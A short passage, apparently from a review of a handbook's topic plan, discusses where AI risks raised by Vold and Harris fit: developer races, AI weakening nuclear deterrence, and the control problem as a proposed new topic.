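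The gap is smaller than it looks from the section titles, because several of the dangers that Vold and Harris discuss would fit the existing plan. One is a race between developers, in which a team that pauses to make its system safe loses its lead to a less careful rival. That could go under Business, Industry, and Finance, or under Conflict if the rivals are states. Another is that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends partly on submarines that an enemy cannot find. If AI made them easier to find, or if a government believed that it had, a first strike could become more tempting. This belongs under Conflict. The control problem is harder to place, since it requires neither an enemy nor any bad intention. Hacker has invited proposals for new topics, and it would be a good one.
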